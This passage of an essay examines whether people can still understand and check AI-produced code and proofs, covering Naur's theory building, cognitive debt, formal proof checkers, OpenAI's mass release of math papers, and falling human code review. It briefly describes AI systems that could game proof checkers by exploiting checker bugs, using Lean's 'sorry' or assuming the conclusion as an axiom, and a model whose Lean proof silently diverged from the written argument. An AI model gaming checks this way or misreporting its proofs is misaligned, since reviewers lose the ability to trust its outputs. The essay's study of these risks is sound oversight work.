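When people stop understanding some of a program's parts, their understanding of how the parts interact shrinks even faster. Suppose ten engineers each understand a different 100 of a program's 1,000 modules. About 90% of the pairs of modules cross from one engineer's part to another's, so when those modules clash, two people have to talk, and each can explain their own side. If two of the engineers leave and nobody learns their modules, people still understand 80% of the modules, but only 64% of the pairs have someone who can explain each side. If people understood half of the modules, that figure would be 25%.

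In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argues that the main product of programming is this understanding, which he calls a theory of how the program deals with some part of the world. He considers the code and documents secondary. Someone who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world, justify its design, and see how best to change the program. Naur argues that nobody can write all of this down, because it depends on recognising similarities between situations, which can't be reduced to rules any more than recognising a face can.

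In one of his examples, a second group of programmers wanted to extend a compiler to a slightly larger language. They had the full code, extensive documentation and access to the original team. In several major cases they overlooked features that the documentation discussed at length, and proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simple structure. The original team saw the problem instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the original team's help, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure useless.

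Naur notes that there are usually many correct ways to change a program, judging only by its text and behavior. Some fit the theory of the program, and others are patches. A reviewer who checked changes one at a time could therefore approve every one while the program became steadily harder to understand.

His other example was a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. At 200 to 400 lines an hour, a person could read it in 500 to 1,000 hours. But the programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked with it full-time for several years, since its design, and relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code. Programmers at the sites that used it had documentation and training, but regularly ran into problems that the experienced group solved easily. Evidently, someone can read every line and still not have the theory.

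Both cases come from the experience of Naur and people he knew, and he was mainly interested in changing programs. An assessor vouching for one fixed version, in a use that tests cover well, may not need the theory. Few assessors will be in that position when AI agents change the code every few minutes. Naur calls a program dead once the team that holds its theory has dissolved, even if it still runs and produces useful results. People discover this when they need to change the program and can't do so intelligently. By this definition, a program that agents wrote and no person has studied was never alive, unless the agents count as the team. Even if the agents have the theory, the assessor needs a reason to believe what they say about it.

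### Cognitive debt

Storey (2026), a software engineering researcher at the University of Victoria, builds on Naur with the idea of "cognitive debt", which she defines in a later post as the growing gap between a system's changing structure and a team's shared understanding of how and why it works. She distinguishes it from technical debt, the shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Code can be clean and easy to read even when the people responsible for it don't know what it is for.

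Storey saw this happen to a team of students building a product over a semester. By the seventh or eighth week, they couldn't make a simple change without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, reports that Storey has since added "intent debt", which builds up when a team records its goals and constraints poorly. Intent debt may be worse for an outside assessor, who doesn't share the team's memory and needs a specification to check the work against.

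Some programmers object that cognitive debt is just bad engineering, and that clear specifications, thorough reviews and good documentation would prevent it. Storey agrees in principle, but replies that AI makes it easier for a program's structure to change faster than people can absorb, so even disciplined teams have to hold back deliberately. Megawarne thinks most people didn't understand their codebases before AI, and that AI has only made an old problem worse. If so, the unread share of an AI-written codebase exaggerates how much understanding companies have lost, but that doesn't mean losing more would be safe.

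Storey suggests that at least one person should fully understand each AI-written change before it ships. That would not by itself ensure that anyone understands how the changes fit together, so she also recommends regular meetings in which the team rebuilds its shared understanding.

### What developers learn when AI writes the code

The person who submits a change is the obvious candidate to understand it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how well people understand code after using AI to write it. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Half could use an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks as fast as they could. They then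 took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on the concepts behind Trio, reading code and finding errors in it.

Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the average scores as 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points. Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 points on the 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points, so one of these figures is slightly off. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in a hundred experiments. The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors, the skill an assessor would most want reviewers to have. People with AI scored lower at every level of experience, and more than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

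Scores varied widely within the AI group. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted participants by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
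| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have learned more anyway. The quiz also came immediately after at most 35 minutes of work with an unfamiliar library, which is very different from years of work on one codebase. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with agents, which need even less human involvement than a chat assistant, but they didn't test this.

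*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports similar evidence from an experiment with logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. People asked for help more often when it cost them less. Those who had asked did worse once the AI was gone, but here too, struggling participants may have been more likely to ask.

Even the programmers who wrote the code by hand got about a third of the quiz wrong, so having a human author never guaranteed that anyone understood the code. But a company that counts a change as understood because an engineer submitted it will be wrong more often if the engineer only passed on what an agent wrote. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would test the engineer's understanding directly, by having the engineer explain the change without AI. The audits would not require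 anyone to write code by hand. Engineers could reasonably prepare for them as the two highest scorers did, by generating the code first and then asking about it until they understood it.

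## What very long proofs show

A mathematical proof either follows from its starting assumptions or it doesn't, so checking it doesn't require years of watching how it performs in use. This makes mathematics the clearest test of whether work that is too long to check poses the same problem as work that is too hard to check. Mathematicians also have fifty years' experience with proofs that hardly anyone can read in full, some produced by computers and some by people.

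### Proofs that outgrew their readers

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that every map must contain at least one of them. They then showed that the smallest map needing five colours would contain none of them, so no such map exists. The second step took about 1,200 hours of computer time, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

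In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting Appel and Haken's proof changes what mathematical knowledge is. A traditional proof is surveyable: a mathematician can read it through and see that it works. Readers of Appel and Haken's proof had to trust a computer for one step, so their belief in the theorem rested partly on something like an experiment. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. Simon's arguments become too long for them to follow, and they come to accept results because he says so.

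A Martian who has only Simon's word is no better off if the argument is too long to follow than if it is too clever, as the equivalence view predicts. Tymoczko thought people had better reasons to trust the computer than the Martians had to trust Simon, because there is evidence about how reliable computers are.

The philosopher Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying was only ever a way of checking proofs, and that mathematicians had now found another way. Readers also sometimes miss mistakes. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the same theorem was short enough for anyone to read, but it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Even the parts of Appel and Haken's proof that people could in theory check by hand ran to hundreds of pages, and as far as Neil Robertson and three colleagues knew, nobody had ever verified those parts in full. They tried to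 verify the proof themselves in the 1990s, soon gave up, and wrote a simpler one with 633 arrangements.

People can also write more than they can read, even without a computer. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of symmetry, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof that classifies them all, which fills some 10,000 journal pages. Daniel Gorenstein, who led the effort, announced in the early 1980s that it was finished, but the proof for one class, the "quasithin" groups, rested on an unpublished and incomplete manuscript of about 800 pages. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap only in 2004, in two volumes totalling 1,221 pages, after other mathematicians had been using the theorem for two decades.

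Aschbacher later wrote that the proof almost certainly contains an error, but that any single error is almost certainly easy to fix, so the theorem is very probably true. This argument works only if the small chances of a serious error still add up to a small chance over 10,000 pages. The quasithin gap was not easy to fix, although the repair left the list of groups unchanged. The volume gap could also become an ability gap, because the people who know the proof are retiring. Several of them have spent decades writing a shorter version, which they expect to take about 5,000 pages.

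In 1998, Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson completed a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than a greengrocer stacks oranges, filling about 74% of the space. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) describes the original proof as a long mathematical text and three major pieces of computer code. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of twelve referees. After several years, the referees reported that they were "99% certain" it was correct, but that they could not certify all of it and had run out of energy. The full proof did not appear until 2006.

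For many purposes, 99% certainty would be enough. But the referees had reached that figure by reading what they could and forming an impression of the rest, so they couldn't say where the remaining doubt lay. In January 2003, Hales announced that he would settle the matter with a formal proof, written in steps so small that a computer can check each one.

### How a small program checks a huge proof

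The most extreme example of such checking concerns Pythagorean triples, sets of three whole numbers in which *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) explains that we can colour each whole number up to 7,824 red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, but that this becomes impossible once 7,825 is included.

The first half of that answer is much easier to check than the second. For 7,824, a list of colours is enough, and a computer can test it almost instantly. For 7,825, a proof must rule out every possible colouring, and the number of colourings has 2,356 digits. Heule, Kullmann and Marek produced such a proof in about two days on 800 processor cores (*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, 2016). It takes up almost 200 terabytes. Someone reading 25 characters a second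 without a break would need about 250,000 years to read it.

Each step, though, is simple. Every triple gives two conditions: at least one of its numbers is red, and at least one is blue. There are about 19,000 of these conditions altogether. A program can combine two of them as follows:

1. At least one of 3, 4 and 5 is red.
2. At least one of 5, 12 and 13 is blue.
3. The number 5 can't be both colours, so either 3 or 4 is red, or 12 or 13 is blue.

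The program keeps combining conditions until it reaches one that no colouring could satisfy. A checker only has to confirm that each new condition follows from earlier ones by this rule. This doesn't require any information about why the program took that step, or what a Pythagorean triple is.

*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a later check of the same result, using a checker that the researchers had formally verified. They split the problem into a million cases and produced 389 terabytes of detailed proof, but the checker never needed more than 67 megabytes of memory. Finding the proof again took 508 days of processor time, converting it took 871, and checking it took 2,608, about five times as much as finding it. On the third view, that would be a serious problem if people had to do the checking, but 800 cores could do it in a little over three days.

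Proof assistants, such as HOL Light, Isabelle and Lean, apply the same idea to mathematics in general. HOL Light has a core of about 400 lines, which contains a few basic rules of logic. Only this core can label a statement as a theorem. Any other program, including an AI system, may suggest steps, but the core rejects invalid ones. At the reading rates used earlier for code, a person could read the core in one or two hours and then rely on it for a proof of any length.

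Hales and his colleagues finished a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture in 2014, using HOL Light and Isabelle. According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), an ordinary processor can verify the main statement from the proof scripts in about five hours. Verifying the hundreds of inequalities it relies on took about 5,000 more hours of processor time. Georges Gonthier had already completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005, based on the simpler proof by Robertson's team.

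A proof's length hardly matters when a correct proof checker verifies it, because every step the checker accepts is right, whether there are a thousand or a trillion. Errors don't accumulate as they do when people check the steps. The same check works on a proof that no human could follow, so a formal proof closes both the volume gap and the ability gap for the claim it proves. Freivalds's test showed this for one kind of calculation, but a proof checker can handle any claim that someone can state formally and prove.

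The checker may be wrong. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, the proof assistant Gonthier used. An honest mathematician is unlikely to stumble on a proof that depends on such a bug, but an AI system that gains from having its proofs accepted might well find one. Running the proof through a second, independently written checker makes such bugs much harder to exploit and requires only more computing time.

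### Whether the statement says what was meant

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to decide whether the statement is the right one. Suppose an engineer asks an AI system for a program that sorts numbers, and specifies that the output must be in increasing order but forgets to require that it contain the same numbers as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the system could prove that it does.

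Mathematical statements can go wrong in the same way. In Lean's standard library, for instance, dividing by zero gives zero. This is convenient for programmers, but a statement containing a division may not mean what a mathematician expects when the divisor is zero. Reviewers therefore also need to read the definitions behind a statement, which may be long in advanced mathematics.

Lean users, or AI systems working for them, can also cheat by using the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept an unproved claim with a warning, or by adding an axiom that assumes the conclusion. In the blog post *Updates*, the Lean user gasstationmanager (2026) warns that newcomers may trust an AI-produced proof merely because it compiled. The blogger keeps the theorem statements in a separate folder and uses other tools to check the proofs against them. An assessor can then read only the statements, knowing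 that the AI system hasn't changed them.

Even if the statement is right, the check may not cover the argument people have read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a simple, true claim, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but at *x* = 0 the expression is 1 and this product is −1. Asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors instead. Lean accepted the resulting sound proof, but the written proof was still wrong.

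Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much more important proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof, with a Lean version, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in a finite time. One bound stated in the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives of the input, but the Lean code requires five, which makes its result weaker. In another place, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean version doesn't verify it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

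This matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a great deal to someone who wants to use the paper's intermediate results or learn its method. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the problem is strictly harder than deciding whether programs halt. That rules out a general guarantee, but people can still compare a particular statement with its translation.

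### A verified piece of software

Software can have formal proofs too. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do). In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its 8,700 lines of C code behave as an abstract specification requires. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years, including the time spent building tools for it. It uncovered 144 faults in addition to the 16 already found through testing and early use.

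Klein and colleagues listed what they had assumed to be correct without proof: the compiler that turned the C code into machine instructions, 600 lines of assembly code, the code that starts the system, and the hardware. An assessor can examine or challenge each item on this list. A later project removed the need to trust the compiler by proving that the compiled program matched the C code.

Somebody has to read the specification, which is nearly 5,000 lines long, though not the 200,000 lines of proof. At 200 to 400 lines an hour, reading the specification takes 12 to 25 hours, compared with 22 to 44 for the C code. The proof therefore cuts the reading by less than half, although it gives far more confidence than reading the code would. The Pythagorean proof saves much more reading, because it takes up 200 terabytes and its claim can be stated in a few sentences. How much reading a formal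 proof saves depends on how much shorter the specification is than the work it describes.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems that run across several computers. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly where the verified code met unverified code. This supports testing even software that has a proof, as the fourth view requires. It also suggests that people should spend their limited reading time on those assumptions.

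The specification may be the hardest part for AI work. To prove that a safety monitor records everything a model does, engineers would first have to define "everything a model does" precisely enough for a proof checker. A new training method might come with a correct proof that it minimises some quantity, but the proof wouldn't show whether minimising that quantity makes the model safe.

### Whether confidence comes from other people

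In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis doubted that proofs of software could give anyone confidence. They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, explained it to each other, simplified it and used the result elsewhere without trouble, not merely because a proof exists. They thought nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and dull. They also pointed out that real specifications can be nearly as long and complicated as the programs, and that turning what people want into a formal specification is itself informal.

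Their account explains why mathematicians trusted the classification of finite simple groups despite a gap in the proof. If the theorem were false, twenty years of use would probably have led to contradictions. But the social process isn't as reliable as they suggest, since Kempe's mistake went unnoticed for eleven years. It also doesn't reach most mathematics because, as they acknowledge, most published theorems have few readers.

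The obvious reply is that a machine can check a dull proof as thoroughly as an interesting one. The seL4 proof is tedious to read, yet it uncovered 144 faults that testing and early use had missed. *Social Processes, Program Verification and All That* (Andrea Asperti, Herman Geuvers and Raja Natarajan, 2009) also argues that formal verification can support the social process instead of replacing it. Many people use and criticise the same checker and library of definitions, and every proof benefits from that scrutiny. But the objection about specifications still stands, and a checked proof may still leave everyone ignorant of why the theorem is true.

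### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI put unusual strain on the social process of checking proofs on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If refereeing each paper took 20 hours, one expert would need 14,440 hours, or about seven working years, to referee them all, and no expert knows every field involved.

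In August, the company had released ten results, each with a formal proof in Lean. The collection ran to 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), but a reader who just wanted to know whether the results were true needed to read only the formal statements and their definitions. In October, only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each of the 372 groups of papers has one main result, about 216 main results rest on the written argument alone.

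Problems appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to updating a citation (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). Experts found the sign error, according to a later Infobae article. OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 papers, or 2.4%. The share that needs correcting is probably higher, because few people can have read much of the rest in a day.

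Outside checks so far have been small and scattered. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty papers related to his specialty, number theory, and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts, at around 40 pages, overwhelming. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. So the release is too large for mathematicians to read, and some of it is too obscure for the specialists who try.

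News reports disagree about whether an advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has confirmed the company's results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says it has. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed the findings, though it said they include solutions to "hundreds" of open questions. No outside body appears to have checked the whole set.

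Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the papers to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the papers without Lean versions. One way to estimate how many of these are wrong would be to try formalising a random sample and count the failures. OpenAI could probably formalise more than a sample. By its account, reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, its model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and 17 to formalise and verify the solution. If that ratio were typical, formalising everything would add about a fifth to the time. It may not be typical, since some fields have far fewer definitions ready in Lean than others.

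Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified papers first, which would have spared other mathematicians some of the checking. They would still have had to judge whether each result was new and whether the question mattered, because a Lean proof establishes neither, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

OpenAI has since taken the opposite approach with a single large proof. On 26 October it announced that its model had proved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics. Hindustan Times reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that the company is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Until it is released, nobody outside can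 challenge it, so it has no assurance as defined here.

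## What happens to human review when output rises

Most AI output comes without a formal proof, so people still have to decide whether to accept it. The four views have different implications for what happens when output rises sharply. If the cost view is right, a company can keep reading everything by adding reviewers or producing less. On the third view, reading falls behind whenever work gets cheaper to produce but not to check. If reading does fall behind, the company loses its grounds for confidence on the equivalence view, but may lose very little on the fourth view.

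### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. The unnamed company sells customer-support software and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. Developers could use AI coding tools with no spending limit. By the end of the study period, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, and the average active developer was opening 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

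To estimate AI's effect, the researchers compared each developer's output with their own earlier output, then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Simply comparing AI users with everyone else would have been misleading, because early users were already far more productive. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after starting to use AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22. The developer's output has grown by 30% and theirs by 10%, so AI's estimated effect is about 18% (1.3 ÷ 1.1). This is a difference-in-differences design, called "staggered" because developers started using AI at different times. It assumes that the developer would otherwise have followed the same trend as the colleagues. Output was flat in the months before developers started using AI, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

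The main estimate is that a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and by 46% in total at the level of use seen in April 2026. The exact size of the increase is uncertain. A simple average over all months of AI use gave 42%, but two stricter methods gave 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant.

He and colleagues also used this approach on some measures of review. Once developers were using AI, their pull requests took somewhat longer to review. When they reviewed other people's work, their approvals without comment grew faster than their reviews with comments. The shift from human to automated review happened across the whole company, so the researchers describe it without estimating how much of it AI caused. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so there were about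 twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The table gives the reported shares and converts them into approximate numbers for every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025.

| | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pull requests | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a human | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
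| Not reviewed by a human | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

Although the shares fell, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before and commented on about two-thirds more. But the number that no human reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. It looks as though each reviewer had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and most of the extra work went into quick approvals.

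As the cost view holds, the company could have had more careful review. Its reviewers were developers, who could have spent more time reviewing and less time writing code. But the target was based on the number of merged pull requests, which gave nobody a reason to do that. Late in the period, the company also began letting AI approve some changes automatically, so human review fell partly because of that decision and not only because reviewers were overloaded.

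Skipping review also made the company's review process look faster than it was. Before the rise, 10% of changes reviewed with comments took more than about 63 hours from first saved version to merging. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged changes, the same threshold peaked near 66 hours and then fell because more of them bypassed careful review.

### Approval without comment

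The study has no record of how long reviewers spent reading, so it is unclear why some approved changes without comment. A reviewer may have read the change closely and found nothing wrong, or may have approved it without reading it. An AI reviewer may also have already raised every point worth making, since bots wrote about half of all the review comments.

This leaves the unread share very uncertain. By April 2026, the share of pull requests that nobody but the author had read was 32% if everyone who approved a change had read it, and 79% if only the people who commented had. Before the rise, the range was 11% to 61%, so many people may have been approving changes without reading them even then. When an agent wrote the change, the author may not have read it either, so the author isn't much of a safeguard.

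A company could narrow the range by recording how long reviewers keep a change open. The median pull request in April 2026 had 61 lines, which would take 9 to 18 minutes to read at 200 to 400 lines an hour.

Reviewers don't seem to have approved AI-written changes more casually than others. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those with the AI label were as likely as the rest to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the company decided which changes to label and may have used AI for different kinds of work. But it suggests that the volume of changes reduced review of all code, including code that people wrote themselves.

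### Review in open-source AI projects

One company with an ambitious target may not be typical. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public projects from 224 organisations that work on AI, using data from GitHub, a site where developers share and review software. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026.

Among the 337 people who contributed regularly in all four quarters, the median amount of code submitted rose from about 6,300 lines to 17,700 between the first quarter and the last, an increase of 183%. The increase was 202% among those whose work showed signs of AI use and 132% among the rest. Some of the rest probably used AI too, because many tools leave no trace. The 17% of pull requests that showed signs of AI use in the last quarter is therefore a minimum.

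People still reviewed nearly 80% of the changes without detected AI use, about the same as in 2024, but they wrote fewer comments per line of code. In early 2024 they wrote 3.96 comments per thousand lines of reviewed code. By June 2026 they wrote 1.82 for changes without detected AI use and 1.44 for changes with it. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline "suggestive of reduced attention".

Much of the fall in comments per line comes from larger pull requests. Dividing the reported totals by the number of reviewed pull requests shows that the average one without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments on it fell from 1.45 to 1.10. Comments per pull request therefore fell by about a quarter, while comments per line fell by more than half. By the same calculation, the average AI-assisted pull request got 1.11 comments, almost the same as the others, and got fewer per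 line only because it was longer, at about 770 lines. The line counts include automatically generated files, which nobody would normally read, so some of the extra lines may not have needed review.

The gap in review rates between AI-assisted changes and others also depends on how projects are weighted. In June 2026, people reviewed 71% of AI-assisted changes and 79% of others, but a few busy projects supplied much of the total number of changes. When Bodkin and colleagues weighted each project by its number of core contributors, both rates were 78%.

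Review was rarest for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter, usually with the help of automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and only 20% in June 2026. This drop, too, is smaller in projects that were active throughout, where the June figure was 44%. Weighting by contributors also gives about 44%, no lower than in 2024. The drop therefore probably came from a few projects, many of them newer, that took in huge numbers of unreviewed changes, rather than from a general decline. An assessor of one of those projects would still face a large volume gap. Accounts like these supplied 15% of all merged changes by the second quarter of 2026, up from 5%.

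### Cheap reports and costly checks

Open-source maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, have less control over their workload than a company does because anyone can send them work. For example, curl, a free data-transfer program that runs in phones, cars and games consoles, used to pay a bounty to people who reported security flaws. Worthless AI-written reports became so common during 2025 and early 2026 that the project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

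The worthless reports then stopped, but the workload kept growing. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Nearly all of them involved AI, and most were very good. About 15–16% identified a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as before AI, and more of the rest identified a lesser bug than before. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from removing the payment and how much from better AI tools.

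By late May, according to *The pressure* (2026), curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. If 15% of reports identify a new vulnerability, that is roughly one a week. The reports also came in bursts. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, describes receiving 18 in 24 hours, as many as used to arrive in two months.

Better reports made the volume gap worse in one respect, because maintainers can simply dismiss a worthless report but have to write, test and release a fix for a correct one. Reading a random sample would show what share of the reports were correct, but it wouldn't help much, because the real vulnerabilities in the unread reports would stay open. Stenberg points out that attackers can find the same flaws with the same tools.

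Checking a report also takes longer when the person who submitted it can't explain it. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that many people who submit reports now lack the knowledge to answer maintainers' questions (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). They can produce a report without understanding it, so the maintainer has to do all the work of making sense of it.

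Other projects report similar pressure. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) summarises a survey by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality AI work, rising to 31% in projects with more than 50 contributors. In those larger projects, 64% of maintainers said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer. These figures reflect the impressions of 234 respondents (Help Net Security, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, 2026) rather than measurements.

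The respondents also said that AI helps with reviewing, which complicates the third view. They estimated that it cuts the time to write code by about half and the time to review it by more than 40%. If we take the cuts as 50% and 40%, writers can produce twice as much code in the same time, and reviewers can review about 1.67 times as much. Reviewers still fall behind, but by much less than if AI had sped up only the writing. The survey can't show whether the faster reviews were as careful. About a quarter of maintainers had no checks for AI-assisted code.

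### Whether the lost review was needed

He and colleagues found no sign that the company's code suddenly got worse. They looked at reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, usually because it caused a problem. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests at the end of the period than at the start.

Someone who holds the fourth view could take this as good news. The company tripled its output and left nearly a third of it without human review, yet the code did not get visibly worse. Perhaps the tests and AI reviewers caught what people would have caught, or people had never caught much. A second measure is consistent with this. In the week after an AI-labelled change, its author was about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than after another change, but also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature.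 These authors were doing more work overall, without spending a larger share of it on repairs.

However, the share of reverts could stay flat while the code got worse, for several reasons.

When output is growing, a steady revert rate can hide a rise in the proportion of bad changes, because developers revert changes some time after merging them. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month and developers revert 1% of them, always six months after merging. That makes ten reverts a month. If output doubles over the next six months, there will still be ten reverts in the last month, which is only 0.5% of the 2,000 changes merged that month. If the proportion of bad changes had doubled to 2% at the start of those six months, there would be 20 reverts in the last month, and the revert rate would still be 1%. Most reverts probably come much sooner than six months after merging, which would make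 the distortion smaller.

Developers also revert only the bad changes they notice. If bad changes become 50% more common, but developers read less code and the share they notice falls by a third, the revert rate stays the same and doesn't show the effects of reduced review.

AI may also have made it easier to repair a bad change than to undo it. At April 2026 levels of use, He and colleagues estimate that AI had multiplied each developer's pull requests by 1.8, reverts by 1.4 and bug fixes by 2.6. Without the company's list of known bugs, they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired new AI-written code or old mistakes. AI tools also write clearer titles, which makes fixes easier to count.

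Rare faults would hardly affect the figures. If one change in 20,000 made a serious breach possible, the whole study would contain about ten of them. Even if developers reverted all ten, the share of reverts would rise by only 0.005 percentage points. A company selling support software may accept this risk, but someone assessing the code that switches on a safety monitor may care only about whether it contains such a fault.

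Some harms never lead to a revert. Developers learn about each other's code by reviewing it, so less review may leave fewer people who understand how the parts fit together. Code may also get harder to change. An earlier study by He and others found that adopting the AI coding tool Cursor increased the complexity of open-source projects' code in the long term. But a controlled experiment by Markus Borg and colleagues found no penalty when other developers later extended code that people had written with AI help.

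He and colleagues see evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but can't rule out costs in defects, incidents or code that is harder to maintain. This limited conclusion seems right. Much of the lost review probably wasn't needed to catch faults that show up within days, since a large increase in those would have been hard to miss. But the revert rate provides almost no evidence about faults that are slow to appear, rare or hard to notice, which are the main concern of a safety case.

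### Measuring what review would have caught

A company could settle much of this by randomly choosing half of the changes that were about to merge without human review and having people review them properly. It would then follow both halves for a year or more, tracing each defect to the change that caused it and recording how much harm the defect did. Random choice matters because companies normally send riskier changes to human reviewers, which can make human review look useless or even harmful.

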